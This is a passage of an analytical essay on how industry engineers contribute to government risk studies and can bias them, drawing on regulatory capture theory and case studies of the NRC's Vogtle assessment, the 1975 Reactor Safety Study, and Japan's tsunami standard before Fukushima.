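# Industry engineers on government risk studies: what they add to hazard knowledge and how they can bias the conclusions

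## What industry engineers do on government risk studies, and what capture means

A risk study is an official investigation of what can go wrong with a technology, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments have run such studies on nuclear reactors, airliners, pesticides and medicines, and more recently on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In all these fields, many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that build or run it, and the study's findings may cost those companies money. If a government excludes their engineers, it may miss hazards that only they know about, but including them may bias the study towards understating the hazards.

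In 2011 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) directed their staff to carry out a new probabilistic risk assessment of a working nuclear site. This method breaks accidents into chains of failures and multiplies the probabilities along each chain. To apply it to a real plant, the NRC staff had to know which pumps share a power supply, where water would run if a pipe burst, and how the operators would respond. Staff at the Southern Nuclear Operating Company, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, knew these details about their plant. The NRC picked Vogtle as a volunteer site with the support of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and planned to save effort by using the company's existing risk assessment. According to the NRC's progress slides, its staff based their model of accidents inside the reactors on the company's own models. The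 company also supplied plant-specific information and hosted a visit at which the NRC staff checked their assumptions about flooding.

The staff revised parts of the company's model. For example, they changed how it treated a loss of outside power and updated the flood frequencies. But a generous assumption in a part that nobody re-examined would have carried over into the government's study.

Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated firm knows more about its technology than the regulator does. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, splits it into two deficits. A regulator may lack specialists, and even a regulator with good specialists may not know how the technology behaves in use, because that knowledge is local and often unwritten. The distinction supports Dickinson's argument against AI-specific legislation, but it also fits Vogtle well. Hiring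 a reactor physicist fixes the first deficit but does little for the second, so regulators keep returning to the operator's engineers and cannot rely on professors alone.

### Ways into a study

Supplying data is probably the least conspicuous way for industry to take part. Vogtle's records could not show how often every type of pump or valve fails, so the study also needed industry-wide averages. The NRC's preferred source for these relied heavily on an events database kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. Whoever supplies data influences both the numbers used in the calculation and which numbers exist. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation, von Knebel warns that firms can give a regulator only selected evidence and leave it to decide on that alone.

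Firms can also comment on drafts, which lets them contest particular claims and make the agency defend them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the term "information capture" for an extreme version of this. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) explains that US agencies must consider every submission, so an interest group can overwhelm them with complex material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. They found little support for the idea that comments alone have this effect, because businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length. The finding is limited because the researchers counted citations and excluded reports attached to the comments, where a firm trying to overwhelm an agency might well put its material.

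A seat on an expert panel gives more direct influence over what the conclusions include and omit. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members, four of them ethicists. According to von Knebel, the process removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

Secondment goes further, placing a person in government temporarily while they keep a job elsewhere or the right to return to it. A seconded engineer sees early drafts and helps decide which questions the team asks, long before outsiders have a text to object to. The worry is where the engineer goes afterwards, though the evidence on officials who later join industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites findings that firms prefer to hire tougher regulators, and others that commissioners bound for industry become friendlier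 to it in their last year.

Industry engineers may have their widest influence when they help write a method, because later studies use it. The NRC developed its method for analysing fire risk jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the power companies, and people from the nuclear industry supported the trial analyses and reviewed the result. Such a method defines what counts as a fire scenario and how much sprinklers are assumed to reduce risk, so engineers who help write it also influence studies of plants where they have never worked.

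A regulator can also delegate safety findings to a firm's own employees, who make them on the regulator's behalf. American aviation relies on this arrangement. The engineer decides rather than just advises, and the regulator may see the finding but not much of the reasoning.

A single project can combine these forms. At Vogtle, the industry supplied the models and much of the data, and an association of companies that operate the same type of reactor also led the peer review. *Public Meeting Concerning Peer Review of the NRC Level 3 PRA Project* (Drouin, 2014) records that the NRC discussed that arrangement with the association at an open meeting. In the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* for one briefing, an adviser to the agency promises to limit their comments because people from their organisation had worked on the project.

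### Listing hazards and rating them

A risk study can be split into two steps. The first, hazard identification, is listing the ways harm could arise. The second, risk judgement, is estimating how likely and severe each hazard is and deciding whether it is acceptable.

Inside knowledge helps most in the first step, listing hazards. Suppose an operator's engineer says that a drain backs up in heavy rain and that the backup generator sits in the room below. An outsider working from drawings might never have thought of this hazard. Once it is on the list, the engineer's employer and motives hardly matter, because other people can go and check.

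The second step can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell from one plant's records whether an accident has a yearly chance of one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The answer therefore rests on judgement, and a conflict of interest does the most harm here, when the person judging stands to gain or lose by the answer. Even an honest analyst can bias the result. In a chain of four failures, an analyst who puts each probability at half its true value will report a sixteenth of the true risk, though each of the four estimates could pass as a reasonable professional opinion.

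The split isn't clean, however, because somebody has to choose the scope of the study before anyone lists a hazard, and that choice is already a judgement about which risks matter. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes a broad scope for the Vogtle study, covering every kind of hazard, internal and external, and every radiological source on the site. A study of a single reactor would have given no figure for the spent fuel or for an accident that strikes both reactors together. With no low rating to dispute, its readers might not have noticed the omission.

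Leaving out a single hazard works the same way. Analysts routinely drop hazards they consider too unlikely to model, which amounts to rating them earlier and with less scrutiny. So an engineer with a conflict of interest can affect the conclusions without changing any ratings. The distinction still seems worth keeping, provided that a study records what it left out and why, so that other people can contest the omissions.

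### What counts as capture

People who distrust industry's part in such studies often speak of regulatory capture. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never uses the phrase in his famous article. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argues that, as a rule, industry acquires regulation, which is run mainly for industry's benefit. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cites a Texas and Louisiana rule that limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

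In a 2006 literature review, Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. Dickinson quotes both definitions. The broad one is too loose for judging a risk study, because even an engineer who corrects a wrong pipe diameter affects state intervention.

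Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard of proof. They define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting this standard, but they have doubts about even that case.

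Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* treats capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss due to capture, fall below the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. The public would then do better to scrap or replace it. Capture is weak if the regulation is still worth having despite that loss. By analogy, a risk study with some industry slant may be much better than no study.

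The main complaint about this test is that almost nothing passes it. Democracy Journal reports the writer Wallach's view that it is "an exceptionally demanding definition", because it requires proof that regulators abandoned the public interest, not just that firms got their way. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common at present. In ProMarket, Carpenter offers a partial answer, which is to take the public interest from the statutes the legislature has passed and ask whether policy has drifted from them. That works better for a licensing decision than for a risk study, which would naturally be judged by whether its hazards and ratings were right, and people may not know that for decades.

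Requiring intent is also a problem because an official can come to share the industry's view without anyone having planned it. Kwak calls the wider phenomenon cultural capture, and it can happen without bribes or threats. Regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, experimenters labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz. They assigned the label more or less at random, but the stars then received better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial firm by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the bank's own regulator was in the room, and said "No, I'm one of you" when an executive mistook them for a visitor from the new agency.

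Kwak wrote about finance, but the mechanisms he describes should apply at least as well to engineers, who often share training and professional societies with their government counterparts. Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that these mechanisms decided a given outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe.

When a study favours the industry, the simplest explanation may be that the technology is fairly safe. In Nolan McCarty's model, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, regulators in complex fields depend on firms for information even when they honestly pursue the public interest. Results can therefore also lean towards industry without capture, and may even be the best the public can get. Some well-known accusations of capture have turned out to lack evidence. Historians long believed that big broadcasters were behind the US radio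 regulator's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence for this; every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

A later accident doesn't prove that a study was captured either. As Kwak notes about the financial crisis, a bad outcome can follow from a sound decision. Similarly, a study that puts a risk at one in a thousand is not wrong merely because the event occurs. But failure to prove capture is weak evidence that a study's ratings were sound, particularly if the people who made them had something to lose.

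### An invented example

We can deal with some of this without deciding who has captured whom. Suppose a technology has ten hazards. A team of outsiders finds six and rates them all correctly. A team of outsiders and industry engineers finds nine but underrates three of them.

Both teams rated six of the ten hazards correctly. The outside team missed the other four, while the mixed team missed one and underrated three. For simplicity, we treat all ten hazards as equally important. If M is the harm from missing a hazard and U the harm from underrating one, the outside team's errors cause 4M of harm and the mixed team's cause M + 3U, so the mixed team did better exactly when U is smaller than M.

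M will often exceed U, because an underrated hazard is at least recorded, so an inspector or a later study can pick it up, while a missed one gets no attention. But U can exceed M if an official finding of "negligible" leads people to drop precautions they would otherwise have kept, or if the three underrated hazards happen to be the worst of the ten.

The mixed team could instead draw up the list and have independent people rate it. If the raters got all nine hazards right, the only remaining loss would be M, which is less than either team's loss whatever the value of U. They probably won't, because they know the plant less well. But they would still improve on the mixed team's own ratings if they underrated fewer than three hazards and didn't add much loss through false alarms.

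| Arrangement | Missed | Underrated | Cost | M = 10, U = 4 | M = 10, U = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team | 4 | 0 | 4M | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed team | 1 | 3 | M + 3U | 22 | 55 |
| Mixed team lists, independent people rate | 1 | 0 | M | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but the insiders hold back three hazards | 4 | 0 | 4M | 40 | 40 |

The arrangement in the last row has a weakness: engineers who know that outsiders will do the rating may withhold the three hazards they would otherwise have listed and marked down. If they withhold all three, the arrangement loses its whole advantage over the outside team. With U at 4, withholding even two brings the cost to 30, which is worse than letting the mixed team rate its own list. A partial safeguard is to have the outsiders write down their six hazards first, so that the engineers have to explain why any of those are missing from their own list.

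## The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version after taking over the project from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ceased to exist in January 1975. When the AEC commissioned the study, it was legally responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

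### What the sponsor wanted

The AEC already had a risk study that it disliked, a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory report called WASH-740. The report estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. An unpublished 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. The AEC relied on a poll of experts for the probability of such an accident, which they put at around one in a million per reactor per year.

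*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's attempts to calculate the probability of a major accident for the update. One contractor could only conclude that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could still mean two a year with 1,000 reactors. Another method gave a probability so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

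Reactor manufacturers had also estimated the probability of accidents. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, argued that a reactor's shutdown system was far more likely than people had thought to fail when needed during a routine disturbance. All four American manufacturers replied that this was not a credible event. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, complained to superiors of "fake probabilities".

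Yet a few years earlier General Electric had correctly argued that the AEC's standard list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The company had a commercial interest in that argument too, because it wanted the AEC to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better emergency cooling. So the same firm had been good at identifying hazards but very bad at judging risk.

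By 1971, Senator Mike Gravel had asked the AEC for the unpublished update, and the AEC had promised a new study instead. In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to plan it. Hanauer had doubts about the method and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Some of the AEC's leaders seemed more confident about the answer. The general manager thought the report would supersede WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey, a passionate supporter of nuclear power, wanted it to compare reactor risks with everyday ones such as flying, but for about a year he resisted letting Rasmussen estimate the harm an accident would do. Ramey gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave a rough estimate of one in a million for the chance of a core melt with serious health effects. Rasmussen had yet to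 do much of the detailed analysis, so this estimate was mostly judgement.

### Who did the work

The study ran for three years from the summer of 1972 and cost about $4 million. It involved 60 people and various consultants, who put in about 70 person-years of work. Rasmussen directed it part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Eight other AEC employees took part. Seven were safety specialists on loan from the regulatory staff, and one came from the operational side to help with design questions. Most of the others came from laboratories and contractors.

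| Type of body | Contributors named in the report | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AEC | Levine and eight others | Daily management, reactor safety, design questions |
| Government laboratories | Livermore, Sandia, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven, Hanford | Fault trees, failure data, systems engineering, weather, health effects |
| Companies | Boeing, Aerojet Nuclear, Science Applications, Teknekron | Fault trees (Boeing); data, fault trees and event trees (Aerojet, Science Applications); editing (Teknekron) |
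| Research institutes | Battelle, Franklin Institute, Stanford Research Institute | Release of radioactivity (Battelle); whether equipment met its design requirements (Franklin); probability theory (Stanford) |
| Universities | MIT; University of California, Los Angeles; Oak Ridge Associated Universities | Spread of the radioactive plume, non-nuclear risks, health effects |

The list is only a selection, but it includes no reactor maker or electricity company. The industry engineers on it were there for their expertise in fault-tree analysis, a method Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. This analysis was Boeing's only task on the study. Since Boeing didn't sell power reactors, its engineers had little obvious reason to want a low estimate of the risk.

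They depended on the sponsor, the AEC, as did most of the team. The AEC worked mainly through contractors. Walker reports that it had about 7,200 direct employees in 1969, while its contractors had about 125,000 people on their payrolls. A private company, Union Carbide, operated even the government laboratory at Oak Ridge. If there was a conflict of interest on this team, it probably came from the wish to keep a large customer happy.

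The report states that the AEC supplied money and a general charter but no other direction. But Wellock, drawing on a notebook kept by AEC staff member Tom Murley, writes that Ramey micromanaged many parts of the study in its first year, including staff assignments. Ramey did not let Rasmussen choose people for the lower-level posts until May 1973.

### How the calculation worked

The team started each analysis from a single mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. In the report's simplified example, a large pipe breaks, and the outcome depends on electric power, the emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment. Four yes-or-no branches give sixteen paths. But nothing else can run without electricity, so the analysts could strike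 out every path on which the power fails and another system works, which was about half of them.

Each branch needed a probability, but whole safety systems fail too rarely to estimate one by counting failures. The team therefore used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. For example, the safety systems lose power if the plant loses either its alternating current, which supplies the energy, or its direct current, which works the controls. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about two in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The tree continues down to parts that have failure records, such as valves and pumps.

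Reactors had not run long enough to supply most of those records, so the team used data from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, and raised the failure rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. Most of the rates had an uncertainty range spanning a factor of 10 or 100. A computer drew a value at random from each range, calculated the chance that the system would fail, and repeated this many times to show how much the results varied.

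Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if the failures are independent, and in a reactor they often aren't. A fire can burn the cables of two separate pumps, and one technician can make the same mistake on every valve. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The team searched for them at every stage. Where one system's failure would disable another, the team used a single probability instead of the product.

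One chain from the pressurised-water plant shows the arithmetic. The team put the chance of a break between half an inch and two inches across at about one in 1,000 per year. The emergency system that should inject water then fails about nine times in 1,000, a figure implied by the team's result for the whole chain. Without that water the core melts, and the molten fuel almost certainly eats through the concrete floor, so the last link has a probability close to 1:

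0.001 × 0.009 × 1 = 0.000009

That is nine core melts per million years of operation, from one size of break and one kind of failure. The team added up the rates for the chains that mattered to get a total for the plant.

A separate model then estimated the harm. It tracked 54 radioactive isotopes under 90 samples of recorded weather and used census figures for the people living around 68 reactor sites. The team assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate. For each of 140,000 combinations, they multiplied the probabilities of the release, the weather and the exposed population's size.

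### What the team found at the two plants

Like the later Vogtle study, the Reactor Safety Study needed real plants to model. The team chose Surry 1, a pressurised-water reactor, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling-water reactor, because they were the largest plants of each type about to start operating. The Franklin Institute checked whether a sample of the equipment met its design requirements, and the team adjusted failure rates where it did not. Much of the detail about the plants presumably came from their owners and builders, though none of them is on the list of contributors.

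A pair of valves at Surry is the best example of what such detail could reveal. They kept the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of emergency pipes designed for 600. If one valve failed open, nobody would have known. If the other then ruptured, the water would burst the emergency pipes outside the containment. The plant would lose its coolant and part of its emergency cooling together, and radioactivity would have an open path to the outside air. The team estimated the chance of this accident at four in a million per year, and it accounted for most of the risk of a large release at Surry. Testing the valves monthly would make it about 20 times less likely.

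An expert working from a typical design might well have missed this problem, because Surry's pipe arrangement was unusual, as the AEC's own reviewers later noted. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, fifty times the one-in-a-million figure that people at the AEC were used to. With the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980, the chance of a core melt would be one in 200 every year. Wellock writes that the results surprised even Rasmussen.

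The ranking of causes was as unexpected as the total. Regulators and their critics had argued for years about a sudden break in a large cooling pipe. At Surry, breaks wider than six inches contributed about three core melts per million years, while those under two inches contributed about 20. Small breaks were ten times as common, and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. Human error also ranked high. After a large break, for example, operators had to realign the cooling system once the first supply of water had gone in, and most of the chance of failure at this stage came from operator error.

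The team thought most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, since the building would hold back much of the radioactivity. The worst case it reported was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The summary compared such figures with other dangers, and its charts showed 100 reactors as about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

### What the reviewers objected to

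The AEC released a draft in August 1974 and asked a wide range of people to comment, including environmental groups and bodies representing reactor makers, engineering firms and electricity companies. This is the clearest way the nuclear industry took part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) lists about 90 replies, totalling 1,800 pages. The team decided that most of the comments needed no response, but the revision corrected serious errors in the estimates of harm. The predicted number of later cancer deaths rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had used a wrong figure for how long radioactive caesium stays in the environment. The estimated area that people would have to leave grew tenfold. The estimated rate of core melts fell only slightly, from six to five per 100,000 years.

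Some of the sharpest technical comments came from within the study's sponsor, the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1974 its regulatory staff (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974) told Rasmussen that the draft gave an uncertainty for its final risk figures but showed no calculation to support it. They doubted that two plants could represent 100, and believed that the type of average the study used had made the accident probabilities too low by a factor of about two.

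They also thought the team had dismissed severe earthquakes too quickly. The draft put the chance of a quake beyond the plant's design level at between one in 10,000 and one in a million per year, and the chance that a quake at the design level would lead to a core melt at between one in 10 and one in 100. Multiplying the two highest estimates gives one in 100,000 per year, which seems too large to leave out because it is about a sixth of the draft's entire core-melt figure.

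Even so, the staff agreed that the risk was very low and believed that real core melts would be substantially rarer than the draft implied. They considered the method a breakthrough, but wanted the team to justify its numbers better.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, was much more critical. It had commented on the draft, and in 1977 it challenged the final report in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. At the time, the federal government was using the final report as proof that reactors were safe. One of the group's complaints was about how the study team had dealt with quality control.

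In July 1977 the NRC set up an outside review, which considered this complaint among many others. Its chairman, Harold Lewis, had already led a reactor safety study for the American Physical Society, summarised in Physics Today. The NRC chose all seven members for their technical expertise and tried to balance critics of the Rasmussen report, defenders of it and people who had not been involved. The members took evidence for a year from the industry, the NRC's staff and critics of both.

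In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and statistical methods that were sometimes wrong. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team had concluded.

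They also criticized how the report presented its work. Readers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish, which made proper peer review very difficult, and the review it did receive was inadequate. The summary, the only part most politicians and members of the public read, said too little about uncertainty and did not convey the full consequences of an accident.

The panel also criticized other people. It found that "peer comment" in this field had come to mean anything anybody wrote to anybody, so serious criticism got lost, and that part of the NRC's staff had developed something like a siege mentality.

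The panel included past opponents and defenders of the study, but its members agreed on a great deal. They supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more widely, wherever the data were good enough. The summary records one reservation, from Frank von Hippel, who doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

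The NRC partially rejected the Rasmussen report in 1979. Wellock attributes the report's hostile reception to unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data, flawed calculations and limited peer review.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it, much as it would through a small broken pipe. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. A large part of the core melted, but little radioactivity reached the public.

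Before the accident at Three Mile Island, Rasmussen's team had ranked small losses of coolant and human error among the main causes of core melts, while officials focused on breaks in large pipes. It had also argued that a core could melt without causing a disaster outside the plant. The team had not predicted this exact accident, and Three Mile Island was not one of the two plants it studied, but Wellock says the accident restored the study's credibility.

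The accident is much weaker support for the study's numbers. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 years of operation by large commercial reactors up to 1978. If cores melt once in 20,000 years of operation, the chance of any melting in that time was about 1.5%. The study's summary allowed for probabilities five times higher, which would raise the chance to about 7%. The country may just have been unlucky, so a single accident can't settle the matter. But it counts against the estimate, and more heavily against the view of the AEC's regulatory staff, who had thought the estimate too high.

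The accident also exposed a failure at the NRC that had little to do with the study. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC paid too little attention, in both its research and its regulation, to small losses of coolant, routine disturbances and human error, although the Rasmussen report had shown that they mattered. The invented example in the previous section assumed that someone could act on a hazard once it was on record. Here the hazard was on record with a high rating, and the NRC had still not given it enough priority.

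### Where the faults came from

The misleading summary came mostly from the sponsor. Wellock traces its comparison of nuclear and everyday risks to Ramey, who had wanted one before the team had any results. The charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades. According to a footnote, no similar figures existed for other kinds of disaster. That was a fair reason to leave cancers out of the comparison, but the charts still made reactors look safer than the full results did. The team wrote that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, but many readers probably took the comparison with meteorites to mean that it was.

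Some of the uncertainty was unavoidable, because reactors that had only just started up had no long failure records and there was no reliable way to estimate common-cause failures. But the team could have reported wider margins of error, and better statisticians might have insisted on it. The report mentions only a small consulting contract for probability theory. This shortage of statistical expertise may be the clearest weakness in the staffing, and recruiting more reactor engineers, from industry or elsewhere, would not have fixed it.

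Staffing may also have biased the study towards overstating the risk. Lewis and colleagues found that regulatory caution had influenced the choice of uncertain figures throughout the report. This is roughly what one would expect, since seven of the AEC's people came from the regulatory staff, where cautious assumptions were normal practice. Training and habit could bias industry engineers in much the same way, though the worry with them is that they will understate the risk.

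It is less clear that the team suffered from having no plant operators. The draft had not calculated the risk from large electrical fires, and the team added it only after one broke out at the Browns Ferry plant. Someone who worked around a plant's cables might have pushed to include it earlier. But Epler had already named electrical fires as a common cause of failure in 1969, so the team could have learned of the risk without help from industry.

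Operators would also have known how crews improvise in an emergency. Lewis and colleagues thought the team had overstated the risk by giving no credit for this improvisation, and they cited Browns Ferry as an example. Adding that credit would have lowered the core-melt estimate, but shortly afterwards the crew at Three Mile Island made an accident worse.

The dispute over shutdown systems suggests what the reactor makers might have contributed. The team put the chance that Surry's shutdown systems would fail at about four in 100,000. That is well below the one in 1,000 that the AEC's staff had proposed, but more than ten billion times General Electric's figure for its own boiling-water design. After comments on the draft, the team tripled its estimate for some shutdown failures in the boiling-water plant. General Electric's engineers could probably have explained that plant's shutdown system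 better than anyone on the team, but they seem unlikely to have suggested the increase.

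## Japan's tsunami standard before the Fukushima accident

In Japan, power company engineers sat on the panel that decided how to estimate the largest tsunami a nuclear plant might face. The panel was a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional body, and it published its method in February 2002 as *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*. Nine years later, a tsunami more than twice the height estimated with this method flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

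The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### How the method worked

When TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s, it simply took the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached nearby in 1960, which was 3.1 metres. It put the first four reactors on ground 10 metres high. (TEPCO measured heights from a reference level at a local port, about 0.7 metres below the mean level of Tokyo Bay.)

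The 2002 method replaced this with computer simulation. The Science Council of Japan's *Tsunami Countermeasures at Japan's Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes the steps. An analyst first simulated past tsunamis and compared the results with the traces those tsunamis had left on land. Once the simulation matched well enough, the analyst ran it for possible future earthquakes and took the highest wave at the site as the design height.

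The answer therefore depended on which earthquakes the analyst tried. In principle, these included possible earthquakes at the boundary between tectonic plates as well as recorded ones. But the method's reference maps showed no tsunami source along the Japan Trench off Fukushima, where one plate slides under another. The method also had no procedure for quickly adding new findings about tsunami sources.

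The method gave a tsunami height of 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO raised some seawater pumps and reported the result to NISA. For Onagawa, a plant further north, the method gave 13.6 metres because the analysts included a large earthquake off the Sanriku coast. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 metres at Onagawa, and the plant stood on ground at 14.8 metres. So the simulations could work well if analysts included the right kind of earthquake.

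NISA came to rely on the method largely because the government had little tsunami guidance of its own. The official earthquake guideline of 1981 set no requirements for tsunamis. A 2006 revision required operators to protect their plants against tsunamis that were very rare but reasonable to expect, without specifying how to calculate their height. When NISA then ordered a safety re-check of existing plants, TEPCO used the society's method again and calculated a height of 6.1 metres.

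The method also gained influence abroad. Toshiaki Sakai (2007), a TEPCO employee, presented *Tsunami Evaluation Method for Nuclear Power Stations in Japan* at an international workshop. According to the subcommittee's minutes for November 2009, the International Atomic Energy Agency had been running workshops to promote the method in Asia.

### Who sat on the subcommittee

After the accident, press reports said that power companies and their associates made up most of the subcommittee. The society's president, Kenji Sakata (2011), replied in a short public statement that many members did come from power companies, but did not say how many or who had paid for the work. Sakata wrote that these members were safety specialists who had joined to advise on what planners and designers needed in practice. Sakata also argued that no one's interests could have influenced the report, because it rested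 on a thorough survey of past tsunamis and an objective procedure.

That is a reasonable defence of the simulations, because other people could repeat them. It is a much weaker defence of the choice of earthquakes, because adding one to the list could cost a power company a lot of money.

Later records give a clearer picture of the subcommittee's membership. Of the first 19 people on its December 2012 roster, seven worked for companies that ran power plants, one for a TEPCO engineering subsidiary and two for the Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry (CRIEPI), the power companies' research body. The other nine came from universities and public institutes. A University of Tokyo professor chaired the group, and its chief secretary came from CRIEPI, where the group had met in 2009. These records are consistent with what Sakata conceded, but they don't establish who had a majority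 in 2002.

The funding is less clear. A 2021 agenda of the parent committee lists the tsunami work as commissioned research, meaning an outside client pays the society for it. The same agenda has an item on setting up such panels objectively and openly.

By 2009 the subcommittee was also working on a probabilistic method. Where the science was unsettled, it used a questionnaire to decide how much weight to give each possible answer. The February 2009 minutes record someone asking whether the form had biased respondents by showing them the answers from an earlier round. The reply was that repeated rounds with feedback were normal in earthquake studies. Many expert surveys work this way, but part of the risk judgement still rested on the opinions of whoever received the form.

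### The forecast and the 2008 calculation

In 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a forecast that conflicted with the society's maps. The headquarters considered an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 possible anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, including off Fukushima. It would be the same kind of earthquake as the one off Sanriku in 1896, which raised an enormous tsunami although people on land felt only modest shaking. There was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the headquarters did not supply a fault model that engineers could use in a simulation.

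According to the Science Council, an expert whom TEPCO consulted in February 2008 said that nobody could rule out such an earthquake and that the company should take it into account. Later that year, TEPCO took a fault model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima and simulated the tsunami. In the simulation, the water reached 9.3 metres near unit 2, just below ground level. But at the southern end of the site, which had no breakwater in front of it, the water reached 15.7 metres and flooded the area around the unit 4 reactor building to a depth of 2.6 metres.

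In 2006 TEPCO had already told a study group run by NISA and its technical support body that a flood one metre above the ground at unit 5 would disable the electrical equipment. In 2007 the support body estimated how likely each of 16 past incidents would be to damage a reactor core if it happened at a Japanese plant. For one type of boiling-water reactor, it put the chance of core damage at about 3.5% after a flood like the one at the Blayais plant in France in 1999. The chance was below one in 100 million for each of the other 15 incidents. The analysts recommended watertight doors and similar measures.

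TEPCO staff estimated that a breakwater against the larger wave would cost tens of billions of yen and take four years. The company did not build one. In 2009 it asked the JSCE, whose maps had left out the source of the forecast earthquake, to work out a suitable model of that source. The society planned to answer by October 2012.

TEPCO had also simulated the Jogan tsunami of the year 869, using a draft paper by Kenji Satake, a seismologist on the subcommittee. The simulated tsunami reached about 9 metres, below the level of the reactor buildings but high enough to disable the seawater pumps. When NISA learned of this figure in 2009, the official responsible saw no urgency and did not pursue it.

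| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Built the first four units at 10 m |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 m | Raised pumps |
| 2007 | Fukushima Prefecture's flood map | About 5 m | None needed |
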